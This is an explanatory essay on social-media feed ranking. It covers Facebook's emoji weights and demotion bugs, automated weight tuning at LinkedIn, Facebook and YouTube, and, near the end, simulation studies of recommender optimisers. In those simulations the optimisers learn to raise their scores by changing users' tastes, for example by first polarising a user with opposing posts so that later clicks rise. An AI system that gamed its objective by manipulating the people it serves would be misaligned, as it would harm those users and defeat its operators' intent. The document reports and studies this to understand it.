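In 2017, before it introduced MSI, Facebook made each reaction emoji worth five likes. Merrill and Oremus (2021) explain in the Washington Post report *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* that Facebook took an emoji as a sign that the post had made a stronger impression, because choosing one takes an extra step. This reasoning applies equally to delight and disgust. A staff member warned that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague replied, "It's possible."

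In 2019 data scientists compared the reactions to different kinds of post and found that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on low-quality political news, political and health misinformation, and posts against vaccines. Here the objective itself was at fault, because it gave 100 angry reactions as many points as 500 likes. It would have done so even if no author had changed what they wrote.

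Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that the Post's headline singled out anger when Facebook had given the same weight to all the new emojis. Weekly totals from 2020 partly support the objection. Users clicked "like" 63 billion times a week, "love" 11 billion times and "angry" 429 million times. At five points per emoji, love would have added 55 billion points and anger about 2.1 billion, less than 2 per cent of the total for the three. Anger could therefore have had little influence on the average post. It still mattered because it was concentrated on certain kinds of post, and the feed ranks posts against one another.

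Facebook took about three years to remove the weight on "angry" reactions. It cut all reactions to four points in 2018. In 2019 staff proposed lower values for reactions common on toxic posts, but the company decided against treating emotions differently. In 2020, after research showed that people consistently disliked receiving angry reactions to their own posts, it cut every reaction to 1.5 points, and that September it set "angry" to zero and "love" and "sad" to two. The team had hesitated between zero and 0.5 for "angry". According to a planning document that Metz quotes, it consulted the communications staff to see whether one was "more externally defendable", so a full explanation of the zero would include public relations as well as evidence.

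Company data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active as before, although the company had feared losing activity. The improvement can't all be attributed to the angry face, because Facebook changed several other things in the same revision. Until then, for example, a comment consisting of a single full stop had been worth 15 likes.

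### Publishers and parties adapt

Mosseri had told publishers in his announcement that pages whose posts drew few reactions or comments could expect the biggest losses, and that posts that started conversations would do better. He also promised to keep demoting "engagement bait", posts that goad people into commenting. But a publisher can get comments without asking for them by choosing a subject that people will argue about.

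Publishers had good reason to try. In the first half of 2018, traffic fell from the previous six months by 13 per cent at BuzzFeed, 46 per cent at Breitbart and 53 per cent at Topix, a site of local forums. Facebook had warned of such losses, so they were a planned effect. That autumn Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, emailed a senior Facebook official about an unplanned effect. A BuzzFeed list of things "almost all white people are guilty of saying" had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while its news videos and its articles on self-care and animals struggled. He wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

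Peretti had a commercial interest, but Facebook's researchers checked his complaint. An analysis in November 2018 found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments beneath them were more negative, and the same pattern held across 13 other popular publishers and sites. This correlation doesn't show that negative comments caused the clicks, because a divisive article might attract both by itself. The divisive article does better either way, so the distinction hardly matters to an editor deciding what to run next. Nieman Lab (2021) cites a 2019 report that found articles on abortion, religion and guns rising after the change, with "angry" the dominant reaction on many publishers' pages.

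Political parties described the same pressure to Facebook's researchers, who wrote it up in April 2019. The social media team of one unnamed Polish party estimated that the new formula had moved its posts from half negative to 80 per cent negative. Spanish parties said they tried to avoid harsh attacks on opponents, but that "you use what works". Researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India. These accounts, including the Polish estimate, come from people who might prefer to blame Facebook for their own tone. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a digital security firm's finding that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43 per cent in 15 months. That rise is hard to attribute to the formula, because the 15 months began with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, before the formula changed.

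Facebook's trials before the launch could hardly have revealed any of this, because publishers had no reason yet to write differently. A later A/B test would not detect it either, because a party that starts writing nastier posts sends the same ones to its followers in both test groups. Staff learned of the adaptation from an email, conversations with parties and an analysis of comments.

Researchers outside the company have had to infer the effects from public data. Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah (2022), in *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties*, found that local Republican parties' posts received twice as many shares in total as local Democratic parties' posts in the first half of 2019, although the Democrats posted more often. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* adds that engagement with Republican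 pages did not jump similarly on Twitter, which makes a cause specific to Facebook more likely. Reuning cautioned that nobody could identify that cause without access to the algorithm.

Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, collected the lists of pages and groups that 1,115 American users followed and examined posts from a sample of them. They conclude that the 2018 change sharply raised the political share of what these users could see, mainly by reducing the amount of non-political content. They had the posts of the followed pages but not the users' feeds, so they could not observe what Facebook had shown anyone. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) concludes that more detailed data are needed to determine the precise role of the different weights.

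### Repairs and replies

Facebook's data scientists traced much of the trouble to a component they called downstream MSI. It raised a post in a user's feed if the system predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again. A post could therefore rise because it was likely to start arguments among people the user had never met. In early tests, weakening this component for political and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. When staff proposed extending the change, Zuckerberg was open to a test but, according to a memo about the meeting, would not launch it if it meant "a material tradeoff with MSI".

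The company disputed how journalists told this story. "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No," said its spokesman Andy Stone, but its researchers had made a narrower claim. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021), then Facebook's head of global affairs, rejected the charge that the company ignores inconvenient research and argued that some proposed fixes do more harm to other goals than good. The record partly supports him, since Facebook did adopt several of its researchers' proposals, and it is reasonable to weigh drawbacks before making a change. With the angry face, however, the company delayed for more than a year because it feared harm that didn't appear when it made the change.

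Before the leak, Clegg had also written that Facebook's systems "are not designed to reward provocative content", and Newton pressed him on this claim in *Nick Clegg tries to reset the conversation*. The claim can be true of what the designers intended, since the formula had no term for provocation. But the formula rewarded posts for drawing long comments, and provocative posts turned out to draw them easily. James Barnes, who left Facebook in 2019, told the Journal that the platform had grown so complex that the company did not understand how the change might backfire.

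In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Further changes followed, and their effect on news was larger than that of the 2018 formula. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) examined more than five million posts from 40 American news organisations. Reactions per post fell by about 78 per cent between 2021 and 2024, while reactions to 21 pages unrelated to news, such as those of shops and sports leagues, rose. The news organisations had not posted less. Reactions only approximate how many people saw a post, but the rise on other pages makes a general loss of interest in Facebook an unlikely explanation. Low-quality outlets lost the most reactions, but high-quality ones also lost some. After the company, renamed Meta in late 2021,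 reversed the policy in January 2025, reactions to news recovered, especially for low-quality outlets.

### A fault in the demotions

Facebook demotes many posts it considers harmful instead of deleting them, reducing their scores so that they appear lower in the feed. In 2019 a data scientist noticed that demotions could fail because scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but a few posts reached a billion. A typical demotion halved a post's score, so a post that started at a billion stayed at the top after one demotion and would have needed 21 to fall below 500. "Scary thought: civic demotions not working," an employee wrote, according to Merrill and Oremus.

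A more serious failure began with a bug that Facebook introduced in the same year and did not notice until October 2021. The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022) describes it from an internal report. Engineers saw a surge of misinformation in the News Feed. The feed was distributing posts that it should have demoted, from accounts that fact-checkers had repeatedly caught spreading falsehoods, and views of these posts rose by as much as 30 per cent worldwide. The engineers could not find the cause. The surge subsided after a few weeks and then returned several times, until they fixed the bug on 11 March 2022. During that period the system also failed to properly demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media.

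The internal report called this a "massive ranking failure" and estimated that it had exposed as much as half of all News Feed views to potential "integrity risks". That figure counts views in which a demotion might have failed, whether or not the content was harmful. The Verge added later the same day that the 30 per cent applied to the repeat offenders, and that Facebook could still delete posts that outright broke its rules. Facebook rated the incident at the second-highest level on its internal emergency scale.

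Joe Osborne, a spokesman for Meta, confirmed that the company had "detected inconsistencies in downranking on five separate occasions", traced them to a software bug and fixed it. He described the increases in its internal metrics as small and temporary. In an AFP report published by The Jakarta Post, *Internal bug promoted problematic content on Facebook* (2022), he added that The Verge had "vastly overstated" the bug. Meta and The Verge agree that the bug existed, that it recurred and when it ended, but they disagree about how large its effect was. Meta published no figures that would settle this, and it did not explain why a bug from 2019 had no noticeable effect for about two years.

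Facebook's stated policy was to push these posts down, but the software intermittently failed to do so. Neither the formula nor any adaptation by authors was the cause. Engineers noticed the failure when misinformation surged, and then had to trace it through a system with many interacting parts. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, lists a note from an employee lamenting the loss of an internal tool that had helped employees see why a given post ranked where it did.

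### Keeping track of a thousand models

At Instagram, which Meta also owns, engineers came to have trouble even knowing which models were running and what each one was for. At the beginning of 2023 the app had about ten models running on graphics processors, and staff released and monitored them by hand, according to a talk abstract from @Scale, an engineering conference. Two years later it had more than 1,000 models in all. Meta's *Journey to 1000 models* (2025) explains the increase. Separate models rank the main feed, the short-lived posts called Stories, the Reels videos, the comments under a post and the notifications. Each of these uses several models in sequence, from a rough early selection to a careful final ranking, and engineers constantly run experimental versions alongside the main ones.

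Individual teams kept their own lists of models, if they kept any. When an alarm went off, the engineer on duty had to find the model's owner and ask what the model did, because an engineer can switch off an experiment that serves a small share of users, but not the main model behind a feed. Meta therefore built a registry, a central record of each model's purpose and grade of importance. The label "ig_stories_tray_mtml", for example, stands for Instagram, Stories, the tray at the top of the screen, and a kind of model that predicts several actions at once. An engineer can learn from the registry what a model is for, but not why it gave a certain post a high score.

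Meta also automated launches. Engineers used to copy a whole service, send the copy test traffic until they found its limit, and then move users to it in steps of about a fifth. The load tests alone could take two days. Software now replays recorded traffic to find the limit, estimates the cost and moves the users. Launches rose from a few a week to more than ten, or over 500 a year. At that rate, an effect that takes a year to appear, like the one Facebook found with notifications, would emerge after hundreds of further changes. Teams still weigh a new model's cost against its benefit. In Meta's example, a 1 per cent rise in time spent might justify doubling the computing cost, but a 0.05 per cent rise probably would not.

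For monitoring, engineers defined a metric called model stability, which combines two checks on every prediction a model makes. The first is calibration:

calibration = predicted rate of an action / observed rate

If a model predicts that 3 per cent of viewers will comment and 2 per cent do, its calibration is 1.5, and a perfect value is 1. A model could achieve that by predicting 2 per cent for everyone, which would be useless for ranking. The other check, normalised entropy, detects this:

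NE = L(p) / L(p̄), where L(p) = −(1/N) Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

Here pᵢ is the predicted probability on the i-th of N occasions, yᵢ is 1 if the person took the action and 0 if not, and p̄ is the overall rate, which replaces each pᵢ in the denominator. A value of 1 means the model is no better than a constant guess at separating likely commenters from unlikely ones, and lower values are better. A model counts as stable only if both measures stay within their expected ranges for all its predictions. Meta reports that teams have since found hidden problems in their models and fixed them faster than before.

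These alarms address the undetected fault, at least when it makes predictions inaccurate. They would not have flagged the 2018 formula, because a model that correctly predicts a furious comment from a particular viewer is well calibrated. The better it predicts such comments, the more reliably a formula that awards 30 points for them will pick out the posts that provoke them. The alarms could also miss a fault in a later step, such as a demotion that fails to apply, because every prediction could still be accurate.

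In late February 2025 many Instagram users found their Reels filled with videos of people being beaten or killed. According to Duffy's *Meta apologizes, fixes glitch that caused violent video recommendations on Reels*, Meta apologised and said it had fixed an error that recommended content it should not have, but did not say what caused it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a model, a filter or a launch failed. The fix also did not stop accounts from posting such videos. Between February and April 2025 CBS News identified more than 600 Instagram accounts that posted short clips of real violence. Gambling sites and other banned advertisers paid some of these accounts to slip promotions in among the clips.

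## Automatic tuning of feed weights at LinkedIn and Facebook

Facebook's staff chose the points in the 2018 formula themselves. By then, engineers at Facebook and LinkedIn were using programs to choose other numbers in their ranking systems.

One practical reason for automatic tuning was that hand-set weights go out of date, as two LinkedIn engineers, Varela and Li (2020), explain in *Autotuning for Multi-Objective Optimization on LinkedIn’s Feed Ranking*. Part of a post's score in the feed depends on how likely a member is to click on it, and part on how likely they are to like, comment on or share it, with a "click weight" setting the balance. A new input may improve the model's predictions of comments more than those of clicks, and even retraining the same model involves some chance, so engineers had to look for the right click weight again after each change. They launched several versions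 with different weights and compared them, which took days and used so much live traffic that the team could not run all the experiments it wanted.

### Stating the problem

To hand this job to a program, a team has to write down what it wants in a form that software can check. Agarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Online parameter selection for web-based ranking problems*, describe how LinkedIn did so. In simplified form, the score of a post was

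score = P(viral action) + x₁ × P(engaged session) + x₂ × P(job application)

A viral action is a like, comment or share, an engaged session is a visit in which the member is active on the feed, and x₁ and x₂ are the weights to find. LinkedIn wanted as many sessions with viral actions as possible, but would not let the other metrics fall by more than 1 per cent. In general terms, the task is to

maximise f(x) subject to cⱼ(x) ≥ 0 for every j

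where x is the list of weights, f(x) is the metric the team wants to raise, and cⱼ(x) is the margin by which another metric clears its limit.

The value of f(x) depends on how people respond to the feed, so nobody can calculate it from the formula. Measuring each value takes an A/B test, which often lasts days and gives a noisy result. *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments* (Letham, Karrer and colleagues, 2017) reports that the measurement error in such tests at Facebook is about as large as the effects themselves.

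Testing every combination of weights is impractical. If a formula has three weights and engineers consider ten values for each, there are 1,000 combinations. If each test needs 5 per cent of users for two days, the company could run 20 tests at once, and testing all 1,000 combinations would take 50 rounds, or 100 days, with every user in a test throughout. An optimiser might test 20 combinations, then two more sets of ten, and finish in six days. It would have tested 4 per cent of the combinations and would have to estimate the results of the rest.

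### Bayesian optimisation step by step

Bayesian optimisation starts by testing a few settings spread across the whole range. It then fits the results with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a predicted result and an error bar for every setting, including untested ones. Facebook (2018) explained that the model is used to predict where in the range further experiments would be worth running.

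The predictions rest on an assumption that similar settings give similar results. A common formula for how closely the results of settings x and x′ move together is

k(x, x′) = τ² exp(−½ Σ ((xⱼ − x′ⱼ) / ℓⱼ)²)

Here τ is the amount by which results typically vary, and ℓⱼ, the length scale of weight j, is roughly how far that weight must move before the result changes much. Suppose the team expects no gain on average and has tested one setting, x₁, with a measured gain of y and a measurement variance of η². The prediction μ and its variance σ² at any setting x are then

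μ(x) = k(x, x₁) y / (τ² + η²)

σ²(x) = τ² − k(x, x₁)² / (τ² + η²)

With more tests, the same calculation uses a matrix that holds k for every pair of tested settings.

In an invented example, the only weight is for comments, and τ = 1 percentage point, ℓ = 5 and η = 0.5. A test of weight 10 measures a gain of 1 point, but the model predicts a true gain of 0.8 points because part of the measured gain was probably luck. This correction matters when a program compares many settings. If 40 settings were equally good, the one with the best test result would, on average, appear about two standard errors better than the rest.

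To choose the next setting, the program can calculate each candidate's expected improvement over the best result so far, f*:

EI(x) = σ(x) [z Φ(z) + φ(z)], where z = (μ(x) − f*) / σ(x)

φ is the bell curve of the standard normal distribution and Φ is the area under it to the left of z. The formula averages the possible gains over f* and counts a worse result as zero, because the team can always keep its old setting. With f* = 0.8, three candidates compare as follows.

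| Comment weight | Predicted gain | Error bar (σ) | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 15 | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| 30 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.12 |

The program would test weight 15 next. Its predicted gain is lower than that of weight 11 but much less certain, so it has a greater chance of turning out much better. To account for limits on other metrics, the program multiplies each weight's score by the probability that the weight will meet them. If weight 15 had a 40 per cent chance of keeping job applications above the required minimum and weight 11 had a 95 per cent chance, their scores would be 0.08 and 0.17, so the program would test 11 instead.

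The example treats f* as known, although it also comes from a noisy test. Letham and colleagues account for this noise by averaging the expected improvement over many possible true values of the results so far. On four artificial problems with added noise, their method found better settings than the usual shortcuts did.

Another way to choose the next setting is Thompson sampling, in which the program draws one curve at random from those compatible with the data and tests the setting where that curve peaks. The program therefore often tests settings that are likely to be the best and occasionally tests uncertain ones. Whichever rule it uses, it adds the new results to the data, refits the model and repeats until further tests stop changing the answer.

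### LinkedIn: from two weights to one

Agarwal and colleagues used Thompson sampling on LinkedIn's live feed. Once an hour, software recalculated the metrics and updated the probability that each pair of weights was the best. When a member opened the feed, the system drew a pair according to those probabilities. The draw depended on the member's ID, so refreshing the page did not reshuffle the posts. While the search ran, different members had different weights.

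The system also sometimes picked a setting at random from the whole range, regardless of earlier results. In one run shown in the paper, the search seemed to be settling after 15 rounds, but another random pick began to shift it towards a better region, and it was stable by round 30. *Adaptive Rate of Convergence of Thompson Sampling for Gaussian Process Optimization* (2017), a theoretical paper that also uses a social feed as its motivating example, warns that plain Thompson sampling may stop at a local peak, especially when the noise is large.

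LinkedIn's engineers compared a setting that the program found in 36 hours with the best one they could find by hand in seven days. They reported that the program's setting gave a better trade-off between the metrics and said they had "completely eliminated the laborious manual tuning". The engineers were evaluating their own system, but they had little reason to keep a tool that gave them worse settings.

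Varela and Li later automated the choice of the click weight, α, and had more trouble. They wanted to maximise contributions (likes, comments and shares) without reducing clicks. When they tried 31 values of α, the contributions data was mostly noise. A trend appeared when they tried 15 values over a wider range. They then had the program narrow its search to the promising values, but clicks could change by as much as 12 per cent from one day to the next, and the program could not separate the effect of a new weight from that of a different weekday.

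They solved this by studying the plotted curves. As α rises, clicks rise and contributions fall. The best α is therefore the smallest one that keeps clicks at their old level, b, and the program can find it without measuring contributions at all:

minimise |clicks(α) − b|

Clicks are much less noisy than contributions. The new tool needed two days and 5 per cent of traffic to compare ten weights, while the old procedure could take five days and 10 per cent to compare four. An engineer started the new tool with a script, and it left a single weight running in the feed.

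This automated tuning has an unusually good explanation for the present value of α. A lower value would reduce clicks, and a higher one would reduce contributions. But the explanation depends on the trend in contributions, which the tool no longer checks. If a later model changed that trend, the tool would still match clicks to b and report success.

LinkedIn's engineers also looked for ways to automate the choice of goal. *Identifying The Primary Objective In Online Parameter Selection* (Ouyang, Basu and colleagues, 2020), a patent application from LinkedIn's owner, Microsoft, describes techniques for identifying which of several metrics should be the primary objective.

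### Facebook: tuning with a simulator

Letham and colleagues had used their method to tune six parameters of a Facebook ranking system's indexer, which selects items for the ranking model. The goal was to maximise one metric while keeping another within a limit. They tested 31 combinations of values spread across the range, and the program then proposed three more. One of the three met the limit and beat both the existing combination and everything in the first batch. The two metrics tended to move in opposite directions, so the program's proposals were close to the limit.

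Facebook's main formula, which engineers call the value model, was harder to tune because it contained many more numbers. It consists of the weights that combine the predicted actions and rules that apply extra weights under certain conditions. In *Bayesian Optimization for Policy Search via Online-Offline Experimentation*, Letham and Bakshy (2019) describe tuning 10 to 20 of these numbers at a time. They give meaningful interactions as an example of a goal, a metric whose point values Facebook's staff had set by hand in 2018. A program can thus search efficiently for weights that maximise a metric with mistakes in it, such as five points for an angry face.

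Facebook's *Combining online and offline tests to improve News Feed ranking* describes 11 tuning experiments that measured nine outcomes each. With so many weights to tune, 20 live tests gave little information, and a Gaussian process fitted to them usually predicted no better than guessing the average. The team therefore added a simulator, which replayed users' sessions with changed weights and used Facebook's existing models to predict how people would respond. The simulator needed few resources, but it generally overestimated effects, which the team thinks is because people's time and attention are hard to model. Its errors also grew as the weights moved further from the current ones. The paper says the simulator could not replace live experiments.

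The engineers fitted a joint model to the live and simulated tests, which estimated how closely the simulated results tracked the live ones for each outcome. When they tracked closely, two live tests and 90 simulated ones gave better predictions than 18 live tests. The simulator didn't help with outcomes it tracked poorly until the team had run at least five live tests.

One experiment tuned 13 numbers under three limits, starting from a value model that people had already tuned by hand. If each number could take ten values, there would be ten trillion combinations. The team began with 20 live and 100 simulated tests. Most of the settings tested live broke a limit, and none of the others beat the hand-tuned one. The program then proposed 30 settings, ran them in the simulator and selected the most promising few for live tests, then repeated the process once. After 40 live and 160 simulated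 tests, it had found settings that stayed within the limits and were clearly better than the hand-tuned one. Real people received the feeds that broke limits, and the paper describes the smaller number of violations in later batches as a benefit of the method.

Letham and colleagues note that when a setting could have lasting effects, teams often preferred to make the final choice themselves, based on their understanding of the trade-offs and the uncertainty. These teams get a shortlist from the program and can reject a setting for reasons the metrics don't cover.

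### YouTube: learning the combination itself

YouTube also used Bayesian optimisation to tune a hand-written formula, then replaced it with one that software learns. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) explain in *Learned Ranking Function* that each additional weight makes the search for weights harder, which discourages engineers from adding inputs or changing objectives. In the new system, small neural networks with about 10,000 parameters compute the ranking score from predictions of user behaviour.

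The system treats a viewer as someone who reads down a list and, at each video, clicks, moves on or leaves. For a single objective, the authors prove that the best order under their assumptions sorts videos by

p(click) / (p(click) + p(leave)) × lift

Lift is the future satisfaction expected if the viewer clicks on the video, minus the satisfaction expected if the viewer leaves the list. In an example with invented numbers, video A has a 20 per cent chance of being clicked, a 10 per cent chance of making the viewer leave, and a lift of 3, so it scores 0.67 × 3 = 2.0. Video B has a 10 per cent chance of being clicked, a 2 per cent chance of making the viewer leave, and a lift of 2.6, so it scores 0.83 × 2.6 = 2.2. Video B ranks first, although viewers are half as likely to click on it.

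The subtraction matters because someone who leaves one list may return to YouTube through another. When the engineers set the value of leaving to zero, satisfaction from the list beside the video being watched rose by 0.2 per cent, but the overall metric fell by 0.46 per cent. The learned formula therefore shows why the system should not be credited with viewing that would have happened anyway, which a weight with no theory behind it can't show.

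To balance several objectives, the system adds up their lifts using weights that it repeatedly recalculates. Engineers set a minimum correlation between the final score and each secondary objective, and the software looks for weights that meet every minimum while disturbing the primary objective as little as possible. It tests the weights on videos that it has moved to the top at random, because their results depend less on its past rankings. The same alteration to the model's design moved a secondary metric by 13.15 per cent before the system used this method and by 1.46 per cent afterwards.

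This gives people more control, because a repair in one part of the system no longer upsets the balance elsewhere as much. But different human decisions now explain the ranking, since people choose how strongly each secondary objective must correlate with the score rather than how much it should weigh. They tune such settings with live experiments. The first version of the system raised YouTube's measure of long-term satisfaction by 0.21 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.38), and adding the chance of leaving raised it by a further 0.66 per cent.

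### Tuning in 2025 and 2026

More recent systems update weights frequently, without anyone choosing each new value. *ACT* (2025) describes a program that repeats the whole process on a schedule, such as daily. It tries a grid of weights on past data, discards those that would break a guardrail, keeps the smallest of the rest and exports a new ranking formula. An engineer may therefore find a different weight from one day to the next, but the rule for selecting it stays the same and is short enough to read.

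Pinterest has gone further and tried using reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial which choices earn a reward, to pick weights separately each time a user asks for recommendations. *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (2026), which describes the method, notes that many companies apply a single set of weights to all requests for long periods. With separate weights for each request, Pinterest could log the weights behind a particular page, but it could no longer publish one table that describes the whole feed.

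The reward can also be a learned estimate. *SaFRO* (2026), on short-video search, trains the combination of objectives using a reward model that infers satisfaction from behaviour. A search that the user rewrites counts as a failure and gets zero reward. This is usually sensible, but a user may also rewrite a search because the first results suggested a better question.

Language models are now also used to search for weights. *AgenticRecTune* (2026) uses several agents to propose settings, test them on live users and learn from the outcome, and claims that the agents found important interactions between settings that engineers had missed. *A/B Agent* (2026) stores each strategy, the settings it changed and the metrics that followed in a branching "experiment tree", which could help engineers who read it reconstruct how a setting was chosen. The paper reports a 4.829 per cent rise in the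 value of goods sold in a live deployment. Both papers' results come from the systems' own developers.

In *Weight Coding* (2026), agents edit the internal numbers of a Pinterest model directly. When the researchers selected edits for all kinds of engagement together, every version raised the rate at which people opened a picture to look closer, but saves sometimes fell. Because the researchers were counting saves, they could see the problem and select edits for saves instead, which raised saves by 8.4 to 10.7 per cent per user.

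LinkedIn has also replaced the models its engineers were tuning in 2018. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) describes a newer design but still defines a post's relevance as the likelihood that a member will act on it, for example by clicking or liking it.

### What engineers can still explain

A tuned weight in a fixed formula is as easy to read as one set by hand. Engineers can see that the formula gives a comment, say, four times the weight of a click, but they have more trouble explaining why it should be four. The reason may be only that the program tested 40 sets of 13 numbers, and the set with this weight in it did best.

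Sometimes there is no further reason for the exact weights. Near the best setting, results often vary so little that the tests can't distinguish many different combinations, and a second run of the same program might return noticeably different weights that perform equally well. The exact numbers would then reflect chance rather than the company's intentions.

The more serious loss concerns effects that nobody measures. If the program's metrics don't capture a harm, that harm has no effect on which setting the program chooses, however large it is. The program could also raise its metrics by changing what users want, as some simulated recommenders do. Hand tuning relied on much the same metrics, but a person choosing a weight could object to it for other reasons, as a Facebook employee unsuccessfully did over the emoji weights.

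Automation does, however, force a team to write down its trade-offs. An engineer who tunes by hand can accept a small loss of job applications for a large gain in comments without stating how many comments a lost application is worth. LinkedIn's program could not run until somebody had decided that 1 per cent was the most the company would give up. A manager or an auditor can read that limit, ask who set it and propose another. Limits can also preserve lessons that a short test would miss. Gupta and Ouyang, two engineers who worked on LinkedIn's tuning software, helped to extend the approach to notifications. Slides published by the computing association USENIX show the program maximising visits while keeping clicks above a minimum and notifications below a maximum. Even in a two-day test, the maximum guards against the delayed loss of engagement that Facebook found.

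Written limits need to be set carefully, because an optimiser tends to use all the room they allow. Letham and Bakshy found that their later batches improved partly by moving closer to the limits. If each round of tuning may lower job applications by 1 per cent from the level that the previous round left, ten rounds can lower them by almost 10 per cent without breaking the rule. A floor fixed at the original level would prevent this, but it would also rule out some trade-offs that the company might later want to make.

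Engineers can also learn from the fitted curve, as Varela and Li did when they used theirs to simplify the problem. In a Gaussian process, a weight with a very long length scale hardly affects the result, so engineers can see which of the 13 numbers they tune matter and perhaps delete the others. At Facebook, however, the length scales came mostly from the simulator, because there were too few live tests to estimate them. A weight may therefore seem unimportant only because the simulator fails to reproduce its effects. Engineers could check by changing that weight alone in a live test, but this would use some of the time and traffic that automated tuning was meant to save.

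## Simulated recommenders that profit from changing their users

The tuning programs at LinkedIn and Facebook searched for weights that suited their users' existing tastes. But people's tastes depend partly on what a feed shows them, so an optimiser can also raise its score by making users easier to predict or please.

Suppose a recommender earns a point whenever it correctly guesses which of two topics a reader will click. If the reader clicks on sport and politics equally often, no recommender can be right more than half the time. But if the recommender keeps showing politics until the reader picks politics nine times in ten, it can raise its average score from 0.5 to 0.9 without improving its method of prediction.

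Between 2020 and 2022, three groups of researchers built small simulations to see whether learning software would find ways to profit from changing its users. In all three, it did so without being programmed to. But the researchers had given the simulated users changeable tastes, so the results show what an optimiser may do if it can influence people, but not how much a real feed can influence them.

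### An outer loop that rewards influence

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) coined the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in a system's data that the system itself causes. A news recommender can cause such a shift by changing what its readers like, or by driving away readers who are hard to predict. The shift can be desirable, as when a collision alarm changes its own data by making drivers brake, which prevents the crashes it predicts.

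An incentive to change users can exist without affecting what the software learns. For example, a model trained only to predict the next click is not rewarded for making next week's clicks more predictable. Krueger and colleagues asked whether the incentive would still have no effect once a second program began tuning the model.

They used population-based training, which trains many copies of a model side by side. At regular intervals it scores them, overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly alters settings such as the learning rate. They first tried it on a simple game in which a player's reward depends on its present move and its previous one:

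| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting gains half a point immediately but loses a full point in the next round. A learner that counts only immediate rewards should therefore always defect, averaging −0.5 points per round, although constant cooperation would average 0. Cooperation resembles giving up a click today to make a user more profitable tomorrow. The researchers set the learners to ignore future rewards. Without the outer program, the learners almost always defected, but adding it often led them to cooperate.

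The outer program had this effect because it compared the learners' results. Each learner's own training pushed it towards defection, but some happened to cooperate more than others. A learner that has been cooperating scores about 0 and one that has been defecting scores about −0.5, so the outer program copies the cooperator. None of the learners has to plan ahead. Cooperation was more common in larger populations because they were more likely to include a learner that cooperated unusually often. It was also more common with shorter intervals because the program copied the highest-scoring learners more often.

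Some cooperation appeared even when the program scored learners after every round. The researchers explain that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated a moment ago, and so is receiving the benefit of that earlier cooperation. Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each move from experience, could go wrong in the same way without any outer program. In three of five runs it kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time, although the researchers had set it to ignore future rewards.

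Their remedy, context swapping, moves the learners between parallel copies of the game, so that each has left before its own move affects later scores. If a cooperator and a defector swap places every round, the cooperator always follows a defection and scores −1, while the defector always follows a cooperation and scores 0.5, so the outer program copies the defector. In the simple tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to its level without the outer program, although when ten learners were scored every round, they still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

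The researchers then simulated a news site. Showing readers a topic always increased their interest in it, and readers became more or less likely to return depending on how much the top article interested them. In 20 trials with 20 recommenders each, population-based training made the recommenders more accurate sooner. It also made readers' interests change faster and further, and sped up changes in the mix of readers. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of reader.

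The researchers had built drift into this simulation, so some was certain to occur. The outer program increased it, but only among recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate. Below that level, the program reduced the drift, so a trial with a weak model could have given false reassurance. Context swapping had worked in the simple tests but did not work well on the news site.

The tools in the previous section have less power over a model than population-based training does. Bayesian optimisation adjusts a few settings between runs, while population-based training also copies a model's parameters many times within a run. But any procedure that keeps the version with the best long-term results can favour versions that influence users in the same way, even if a person makes the choice. For example, an A/B test that measures visits after three months will favour a version of an app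 that gets more visits by making people more dependent on it.

### Polarise first, satisfy later

Other recommenders are meant to plan ahead. They use reinforcement learning to maximise the total reward over a series of recommendations, and YouTube and Meta have both worked on such systems. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) point out that a recommendation can earn clicks by suiting the user's present opinions or by changing those opinions so that later recommendations get more clicks. The reward function counts both kinds of click equally. Kasirzadeh and Evans call the second method user tampering, and define a recommender as exploiting it if the same training would have produced different choices in a world where recommendations could not affect opinions.

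Their simulated recommender chose 30 political posts for each of five users. Every post came from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user, for example, began with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10 per cent chance of clicking on any other. The researchers assumed that posts from the opposing side make people more partisan, so each one raised the user's chance of clicking on posts from their own side, up to 75 per cent.

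To see why this matters to an optimiser, suppose that each right-wing post raises the strong left user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts by a tenth of its current value, an invented rate. Thirty left-wing posts would get 12 clicks on average. Showing seven right-wing posts first would get only 0.7 clicks from those posts but would raise the chance to its ceiling. The remaining 23 left-wing posts would then get about 17 clicks, for a total of almost 18. In a session of only ten posts, showing the same seven first would reduce the total from four clicks to about three.

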